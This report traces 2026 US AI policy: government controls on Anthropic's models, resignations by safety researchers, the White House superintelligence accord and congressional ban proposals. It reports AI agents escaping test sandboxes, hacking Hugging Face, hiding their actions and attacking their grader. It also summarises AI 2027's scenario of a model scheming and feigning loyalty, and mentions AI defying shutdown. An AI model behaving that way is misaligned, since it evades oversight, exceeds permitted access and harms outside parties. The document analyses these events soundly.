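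Anthropic first tried to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA tested its changes and asked for more. The company then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The heads of the agencies gradually gave their approval. On June 26 the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

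Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers staff support, computing power for their research, and earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. The draft has four criteria:

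- how far the weakness takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. In June, Anthropic called the problem narrow and officials called it dangerous, but there was no agreed scale for judging it.

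Brown became more prominent as the talks grew more technical. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had eventually understood that it needed to be on the government's side. Another source denied that Brown had replaced Amodei and said his expertise let him go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Brown was no less worried about AI than Amodei. IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* tells how friends convinced Brown in 2014 that human-level AI might arrive in his lifetime. He then taught himself about AI, joined OpenAI and worked on research that led him to expect human-level AI in less than ten years.

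Brown's manner was different. On September 2 he appeared with Lutnick at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina and praised a post by Trump that called data centres an enormous source of prosperity. The day before, Lutnick had told Axios, in *Lutnick* (2026), "We trust Anthropic", because "They've done what we asked." On Bloomberg Television he said the company had "gotten religion". Anthropic had become easier to work with but had not changed its mind about AI, and on September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

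### One administration, several positions

After Lutnick's television interview, the Pentagon said that its blacklisting of Anthropic was still in force. Officials took strikingly different positions that month:

| September 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lutnick | The administration trusts Anthropic |
| 11 | Pentagon officials | The department is about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models |
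| 14 | Trump | Fears about AI are "a hoax", and new rules are unnecessary |
| 15 | Lutnick and Emil Michael of the Pentagon | Meet Brown by video to discuss AI safety risks |
| 25 | Hegseth | The appeals court has "confirmed" that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk |

Some of the differences reflect the agencies' jobs. In March the Pentagon, concerned with its own use of AI, punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much. In June the Commerce Department, concerned about what foreigners might do with AI, punished the company for not restricting Fable enough. The two positions were compatible, and in both cases the government wanted the final say over who could use a model and for what.

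Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling. Treating the two matters separately allowed him to blacklist the company while other agencies worked with it. It also meant that Brown's success with Lutnick did not help Anthropic at the Pentagon.

### Why officials changed course

Researchers who worry about AI risk could see the events of 2026 as a late success. Witnesses at the 2023 hearings had asked for safety tests before release, and Russell had also wanted forced recalls. By July 2026, without a new law, the government had arranged to test new models from five leading companies and had kept one off the market until its maker changed it.

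The officials' main reason, however, was worry that people would use AI to attack computers. The researchers' central fear is of a system that acts against human wishes, which checking users' passports would not prevent. The warning that prompted the June order also came from the head of Amazon, not from a researcher.

The administration also did not act as though it had long taken the researchers' warnings seriously. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in remarks quoted by PYMNTS that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system". The June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation argued that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early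 August but did not publish it.

A wish for control explains the secrecy better. But officials treated OpenAI similarly, which weakens the natural suspicion that they wanted to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman was on much better terms with Trump than Amodei was, but he still had to wait until July for permission to release the model widely. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes him as saying he did not like "the government picking the customers". The agencies also accepted a technical solution from Anthropic within three weeks, which they had little reason to do if they only wanted to hurt it.

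The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* acknowledged that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But it warned that a president with this much secret discretion could let one political party use a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It gave no evidence that this had happened. It proposed that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government disclosed its decision and the company could challenge it in court. Anthropic had asked for something similar on June 12.

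Officials probably acted when they did because of the cyber threat, and they were able to act partly because of the researchers' earlier work. CAISI already had agreements with two companies and staff who could test a frontier model, because the Biden administration had created its predecessor after months of warnings about AI. Mythos also provided the kind of data that Casado had found missing from the 2023 warnings, since officials could now watch a model break into software.

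### What a company can do that a researcher cannot

Amodei could call a cabinet secretary on the night of June 12 and get an answer. Anthropic had something the government wanted, since it was the only AI supplier approved for classified military work until the Pentagon blacklisted it. It could also send engineers to Washington to fix the problem under discussion, and pay for two lawsuits. A nonprofit researcher who thought the June order was a mistake had fewer options, such as writing an article or signing a letter.

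In early June, Trump told the national security agencies to use more than one AI provider. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was nearly ready to do its classified work without Anthropic. The company kept its two limits, but because the military had other suppliers, it could no longer influence how the military used AI. If OpenAI's similar limits hold, Anthropic's stand may have helped make them normal, though OpenAI may have wanted them anyway.

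Anthropic also had far more to lose than a researcher would. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports the company's claim that the Pentagon's exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that estimate. In June it lost its best product for almost three weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale in November raised $81.3 billion. The day after trading began, as the share price was falling, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and even Bannon thought the administration had chosen the wrong day to say so.

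Anthropic has to be careful about what it says because it has promised to work with officials on the release of future models, and so depends on the goodwill of people whose policies it may want to criticise. Independent researchers have no models for the government to withdraw, and they can argue that nobody should build the next one. Anthropic could hardly argue that while building it. Amodei kept criticising the government's approach, but his September essay made Brown's job harder. Brown was on the video call with Lutnick and Michael three days after the essay appeared.

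## The resignations of September 2026 and the White House response

Four days before Amodei published his September essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Trump called fears of this kind a hoax, but by the end of the month he had signed a voluntary accord in which six companies promised to control and audit their most powerful models. The accord left out most of what the critics had asked for.

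### The July letter

That summer's first public appeal from inside the companies was cautious. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors. The letter later had 1,324 signatures. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the signatories included Amodei, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI.

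Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown but were not yet asking for one. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories might have chosen it with the regulatory climate in mind. The government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June and delayed OpenAI's. The mild wording also let people sign even if they disagreed about whether AI was already moving too fast, as the 2023 extinction statement had done. Unlike that statement, the letter made a specific request that officials could grant or refuse.

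Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its title why people who build AI would need the government's help to build it more slowly. If two close rivals both slow down, both have more time for safety work and neither loses ground. But each would do better by racing while the other slows, and worst by slowing alone. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did. A promise to slow down solves this only if each company can check that the other is keeping it, and the signatories said the world did not yet have the tools for that.

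### The Hugging Face incident

The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment, hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. Amodei later wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

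Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident.

In the spring, officials had learned from Mythos what people could do with a powerful model. The Hugging Face attack was closer to what AI-risk researchers mainly fear, because nobody had told the agents to carry it out. A sceptic could still blame careless testing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the case for caution was the same whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". The cause does affect the remedy, however, because stricter security at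 the companies would deal with negligence but might not contain a more capable system that was trying to escape.

### Coxon and the others who left

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, and he was not a safety specialist.

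The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* covered the whole thread. Coxon said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought many OpenAI employees had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's employees understood the stakes, he said, but felt they had to race because someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not make on everyone's behalf.

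His proposals received less attention than his accusations. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements easier to reach. He thought that to prevent a global race, governments might need something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked other researchers to consider whether they would start large training runs without understanding the resulting systems.

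Coxon's posts had 100 million views within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and 173 million by late September. Anthropic did not try to discredit him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. He believed Anthropic was doing its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

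Three more departures became public within about a week:

- Joe Benton of Anthropic's alignment team said he had resigned two weeks earlier. He complained that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing".
- Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, said he had left in August for METR. He saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years.
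- Bilal Chughtai, another DeepMind safety researcher, resigned and said that humanity might be running out of time.

### What a resignation can prove

A resignation is good evidence that someone means what he says. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear as a business strategy, but an employee who resigns has no business to promote. It is unclear how much Coxon gave up, because he left two months before Anthropic's record share sale but may have kept shares he had already earned.

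Resigning also draws attention to what the person saw at work. Coxon could know what his colleagues said in private, and several of them confirmed his claim that they were frightened, so it is about as well supported as such a claim can be. He was much less able to know whether AI will kill everyone, because that is a forecast about systems nobody has built, and his resignation does not make it more accurate. The figure given by Hubinger, who did not resign, is also a personal judgement.

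In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) rightly concluded from Amodei's response that the two men disagreed over whether a company that believes these things should keep building, and not really over the facts. Coxon thought it should not take that gamble, while Amodei thought that stopping would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments. An official could believe every factual statement in Coxon's thread and still side with either of them.

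The number of departures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Frightened employees are more likely than their calmer colleagues to resign and post about it. The four also came from a small field in which people read the same papers and often know one another. But they didn't simply copy Coxon, since Engels and Benton had left before he posted anything. The wave of resignations that newspaper readers saw in September consisted partly of announcements of earlier departures.

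The size of the audience is also weak evidence of the strength of the case. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread drew 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024, although Leike was far more senior and had led the company's work on controlling superhuman AI. Coxon's thread, unlike Leike's, followed a summer of news stories about AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

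### Amodei's plan and its supporters

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face agents made him fear that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

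Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. His objection was similar to that of Altman, who had told the Senate that year that nobody had said what should happen after a six-month pause. Amodei thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said current models could deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers now had something to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

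By "pacing" he did not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
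2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's support, because it might otherwise be illegal for competitors to agree to it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also supportive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

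Mark Zuckerberg of Meta would not support a coordinated slowdown. He argued that companies already have a reason to make their models behave, since nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model from April to September for safety reasons. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies chips for AI systems, called new laws "completely unnecessary". Huang had an obvious interest in a fast race, but Amodei and Altman had interests too, since the leading companies lose least by slowing down if their rivals have to do the same.

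Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, supported the companies' plans to slow down and objected only to their asking for regulation. He said that companies that did not want to build superintelligence could agree not to, but that making their restraint conditional on their preferred rules would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". He added that any company whose product enabled a truly damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits.

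He had a point, because a company that thinks its product might kill everyone does not need permission to stop making it. Altman partly agreed, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before it started. But an agreement between two or three companies would not bind Meta, which had just refused to join one. Lawsuits may deter a company from causing a loss it could afford to pay for, but they come after the damage, and no court could award damages for the outcome Coxon described.

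### "A HOAX"

Trump at first responded casually to the alarm. "It's going to be fine," he told a reporter that week. "We'll have a little gear. Boom." On September 10 he said his only concern was that America might not win. The Los Angeles Times cited an unnamed industry source who thought that most of the administration was accelerationist and that Bessent and the national cyber director's office were the most worried about AI improving itself unchecked.

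Trump became angrier after Amodei's essay. On September 14 he wrote on Truth Social that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and compared the idea to his impeachments and to claims of Russian election interference. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president. He repeated the charge in a phone call that Huang took on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience that robots would not be taking over.

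A hoax requires someone who knows the story is false, and there is no sign that Hubinger, Benton and the rest were pretending, though they may be wrong. Trump's other argument, that a slowdown would help only China, does not depend on anyone's honesty and deserved a proper answer. Amodei had tried to give one by leaving China until the third step of his plan and claiming that America could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Chinese commentators also thought the plan would let America keep its lead, and disliked it for that reason. Alberto quoted the Global Times, a state newspaper, which called it a scheme to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

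House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested on September 28 that fears about AI were a Chinese psychological operation, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). He also thought they were politically motivated, and said that predicting doom was what Democrats do. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had both warned at an event in Washington that AI companies were endangering people.

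### The campaign against the critics

Other critics of the researchers attacked effective altruism. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, wrote an essay against it for the American outlet The Free Press. According to a summary in The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper, he saw the movement as the ideological force behind AI safety and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to spend his cryptocurrency fortune on protecting humanity and then went to prison for fraud, as an example of how such promises can hide self-interest.

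Bankman-Fried's case is a good reason to audit a charity, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face or whether a stronger group of agents could do worse. The theory also doesn't easily explain Musk, who called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014, or Nadella, a chief executive who wanted deliberate pacing even though his company sells AI.

A memo with a similar message was circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that an outside political adviser to Trump had written it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism put "shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans", and named Amodei among those who had built the movement's network. Amodei says he is not a member. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target before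 the midterm elections because of his politics and his interest in safety.

Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group was subpoenaed by OpenAI in 2025, investigated who was behind the hostile posts online. He published his results in the newsletter Model Republic on September 25 as *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

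He found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. They included Innovation Council Action and Leading the Future, two political groups affiliated with the industry, and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. He also listed the White House's account and the All-In podcast, which he linked to both the White House and Innovation Council Action. But he also found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties and from a few on the left who consider talk of AI risk industry hype.

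Johnston's figures show that people with a financial or political interest were vocal, but they are much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. He began by searching for these attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with ties to the industry. A thread that popular would also be expected to draw a burst of hostile posts even if nobody had organised them. Without evidence of payments or shared instructions, affiliation and timing cannot show whether the critics coordinated.

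Johnston, himself an advocate for stricter oversight of AI companies, acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. His analysis, like Weiss-Blatt's map of effective altruist money, is mainly useful for identifying whose claims need checking.

### Talks during the attacks

Officials kept talking with the people they were attacking. On September 15, the day after Trump's post, Lutnick and the Pentagon's Emil Michael had their video call with Tom Brown of Anthropic about safety risks. The Straits Times reported that Michael had publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone, and that Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the midterms. Anthropic would not comment on the call, and the Pentagon said its position on the company had not changed, so outsiders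 cannot tell whether the officials wanted advice or only wanted Anthropic to be quieter.

Trump had dinner with Amodei on September 27, three days after the report about the memo. Some months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The dinner did not signal a change in Trump's position on AI. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had summed up that position in the words of its title only hours earlier.

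### The accord of September 29

Two days later Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of most of the large technology companies. Six people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Others, including Nadella and Sankar, attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

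The text fits on one page and has four layers, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

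Comparing these terms with the critics' requests shows how selective the accord was.

| What the critics wanted | Who wanted it | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| International work on tools for slowing AI development | Signatories of the July letter | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Amodei | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Common safety standards | Amodei | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
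| Limits on the pace of progress | Amodei, Coxon | Nothing |
| A public that would know if a company lost control | Benton | Reports to a committee of the company's board |
| Government requirements | Amodei, Altman | A statement that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |

The critics did best on outside evaluation, but the signatories left hard questions open there too. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* added that there is no common testing method. An auditor that a company can hire and replace has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they at least work to standards their clients did not write.

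Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as almost all that was needed, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text could support either reading, since the companies promised to act whether or not a law required it and also mentioned that a law might follow. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks.

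Trump said he had found "a lot of commonality" among his guests. Huo said on NPR, in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, that there was no such agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a coordinated slowdown while Nvidia and Meta did not. (NPR disclosed that Anthropic gives it money.) This disagreement probably explains why the accord does not mention pace, though all six companies could promise to hire an auditor.

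### November proposals and December deadlines

On the day of the lunch, Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton.

In November, Amodei called for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He welcomed a new hotline for America and China to report AI incidents to each other, and the accord's similarity to his first step. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block dangerous training and would set speed limits on AI that builds AI.

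The speed limit was his most original idea. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, which would give people that long to examine it. Without the wait, the gaps between generations could keep shrinking if each model speeds up work on its successor. A 60-day wait would allow at most six such steps a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however capable the models became.

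Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made against Clark a year earlier. The charge is somewhat stronger here than it was against SB 53, whose main burden was paperwork. Whether the rule would protect Anthropic depends on how Congress wrote it. If every company had to wait equally long, the leading company would find it easier to stay ahead. But if only the most advanced models triggered the wait, the companies behind could use the time to catch up.

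Trump softened his language in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two statements are consistent if he meant guardrails that companies set for themselves.

On December 3 members of the task force met the companies and put dates on the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

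- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for making sure its models do not get into systems unexpectedly.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The dates make the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. The minimum standards are also internal, and companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

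### What changed the president's tone

Trump called the danger a hoax on September 14 and signed an accord against it on September 29. He had moved from denying that there was a problem to asking companies to show that they had it under control. But his position changed less than the signing might suggest. That morning he was still telling an audience that "we do not surrender to fears", and he wanted the companies to police themselves both before and after the accord.

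Direct persuasion by the critics is the least likely cause. Coxon and Amodei got the president's attention, but he immediately attacked them. Their influence seems to have reached him through other people. Johnston cited Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week after Coxon's resignation than in the previous year. Amodei's essay also led OpenAI to promise outside evaluators, and Zuckerberg said Meta already used some. By the time the White House asked for auditors, at least three of the six signatories had accepted the principle of outside evaluation.

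The incidents explain more of the accord's contents. The accord does not mention extinction, but it does cover models that hack into systems, as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models had done. Pressure also grew as the lunch approached. Huo reported that OpenAI had paused training the week before, after its models gained improper access to the internet, and had then cancelled the release of its most advanced model. Yet the Hugging Face attack happened in July, and August ended without an accord from the White House. It may have taken Coxon to make voters care about the incidents.

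The remaining factor is the election on November 3. Lutnick's worry about the midterms and the memo against Amodei both suggest that Trump's circle saw AI as a problem with voters. In the poll Eastland cited, most voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter guardrails. An administration in that position could discredit the people raising the alarm or show that it was doing something, and this one did both in the same week. Congress had also become interested, and a voluntary accord gave Republicans an alternative to offer anyone who wanted a law.

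However, the White House set deadlines a month after the election, when it could have let the accord lapse. This is some evidence that the accord was more than an election gesture and that officials had come to want the audits for their own sake, but it is not very strong, because the companies will do the work and pay for it.

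## Risk researchers and Congress in 2025 and 2026

While the White House was collecting voluntary promises from AI companies, some members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligence or to let officials shut down a dangerous model. By then, AI-risk researchers had spent well over a year trying to reach elected officials, first with a scenario and then with a book.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company uses each AI model to help build the next. With an early model, OpenBrain does a week and a half's research in a week. By September 2027 a model called Agent-4 is making a year's progress every week. Its overseers can no longer follow most of what it does, and they find evidence that it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. An employee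 leaks the evidence to a newspaper.

A committee of executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that China is only months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and the next model pretends to be loyal until it no longer needs people, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with extraordinary power.

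In May 2025, Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

That reasoning leads the committee to disaster in the first ending. Vance may have understood the story and still thought that China racing on alone was the greater danger. His tone had changed since that February, when he mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, but there is no sign that the administration's policy had. The Action Plan, released two months later, did not mention loss of control.

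### The case for a worldwide halt

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues for a prediction Yudkowsky had made in TIME in 2023, that building a superintelligence with today's methods would kill everyone.

Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing down its goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will pursue. Training for one goal can also produce a different one. Evolution gave people a love of sweetness because sugar helped their ancestors survive, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with similarly unplanned goals would compete with people for resources and win. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they could not learn from this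 one because it would kill everyone.

The book therefore calls for an international treaty to stop the work everywhere. Governments would keep powerful AI chips in monitored sites, outlaw research that makes such systems easier to build, and be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest monitoring anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, a limit that would affect many university laboratories as well as the large companies.

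Other people at MIRI use less absolute language. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher warned that superintelligence built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". He also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher saw about a 10 per cent chance that the technology kills everyone. (The survey's median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.) An official who accepts the 10 per cent figure has good reason to want strict precautions, but must weigh the drawbacks of a halt against a 90 per cent chance that people would have survived without one. Yudkowsky and Soares see almost no chance of survival without a halt, so for them its drawbacks matter little.

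Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown. TVW quoted his view that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will filter most of the information people receive. A treaty that put every large cluster of chips under government supervision would make that danger worse, so the two sides also disagree about the remedy.

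### How Greg Casar came to propose a ban

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book at a hearing and recommended it. The book seems to have had more effect on Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Mowshowitz reported that the book itself had convinced Casar of the danger of extinction, which prepared him to react when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

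Casar's public statements fit this account fairly well. In an NPR interview that WYSO published as *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he described superintelligence as smarter than humans, impossible to control and able to defy commands to turn it off. He compared the AI race to a race whose winner crosses the finish line and falls off a cliff. But he also called superintelligence a "superweapon" that might develop nuclear weapons. Casar worries about the system's owners as well as the system, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about what it would do by itself.

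The dates suggest that the book was not enough on its own. *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) reports that on August 10, 2026, almost a year after the book appeared, Casar led 18 members in asking for open hearings with the heads of AI companies. Their letter covered lost jobs as much as safety. Two days later, Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) described him as focusing on data privacy and surveillance. On September 3, he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced their plan to ban superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later, so his resignation cannot have prompted the plan. The Hugging Face attack probably did, since Casar had already led House Democrats in sending OpenAI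 23 questions about the attack.

Soares noticed a similar change in other members. He told the magazine section Intelligencer, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. Then he arranged a meeting with one representative, and about six dropped in, "frantically asking a bunch of questions", such as how much time was left and what they should do. He thought they were asking these questions for the first time.

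This is Soares's account of his own success, and six members are about 1 per cent of Congress. It is still a good example of the pattern Haas described, in which officials turn to experts after a shock they can't explain. MIRI had been saying much the same thing for years. The book gave members something to read before they needed it, but events led them to ask for meetings.

### Sanders's panel and the Pro-Human Assembly

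Sanders had taken up the subject before the attack. On April 29, 2026, he brought together American and Chinese researchers to call for international cooperation on AI safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, he argued that if Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, leading scientists should be able to talk about safety.

The two presidents met in Beijing a few weeks later, and Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry then announced that it had agreed to a dialogue. Sanders deserves little credit for this, because the administration had its own reasons to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He said the talks were possible only because America was ahead, whereas Sanders considered the race itself the danger.

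On September 15, the day after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, the Future of Life Institute held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists scheduled speakers including Sanders and Steve Bannon, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, union leaders, and the economist Daron Acemoğlu.

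Casar and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, represent neighbouring districts in Texas. Both wanted to restrain AI, but The National reported different reasons for each. Casar wanted to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control", while Roy feared mass unemployment. Roy spoke of the dignity of work and said God had given people dominion over the planet, so they should use technology as a tool and not become tools for collecting data.

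An alliance like this can win votes even if its members have different reasons for joining, but it may split when they have to write a law. Roy's reasons would support limits on replacing workers even with a perfectly obedient AI, while Casar's would support stopping a system that nobody can control, even if it never took a job.

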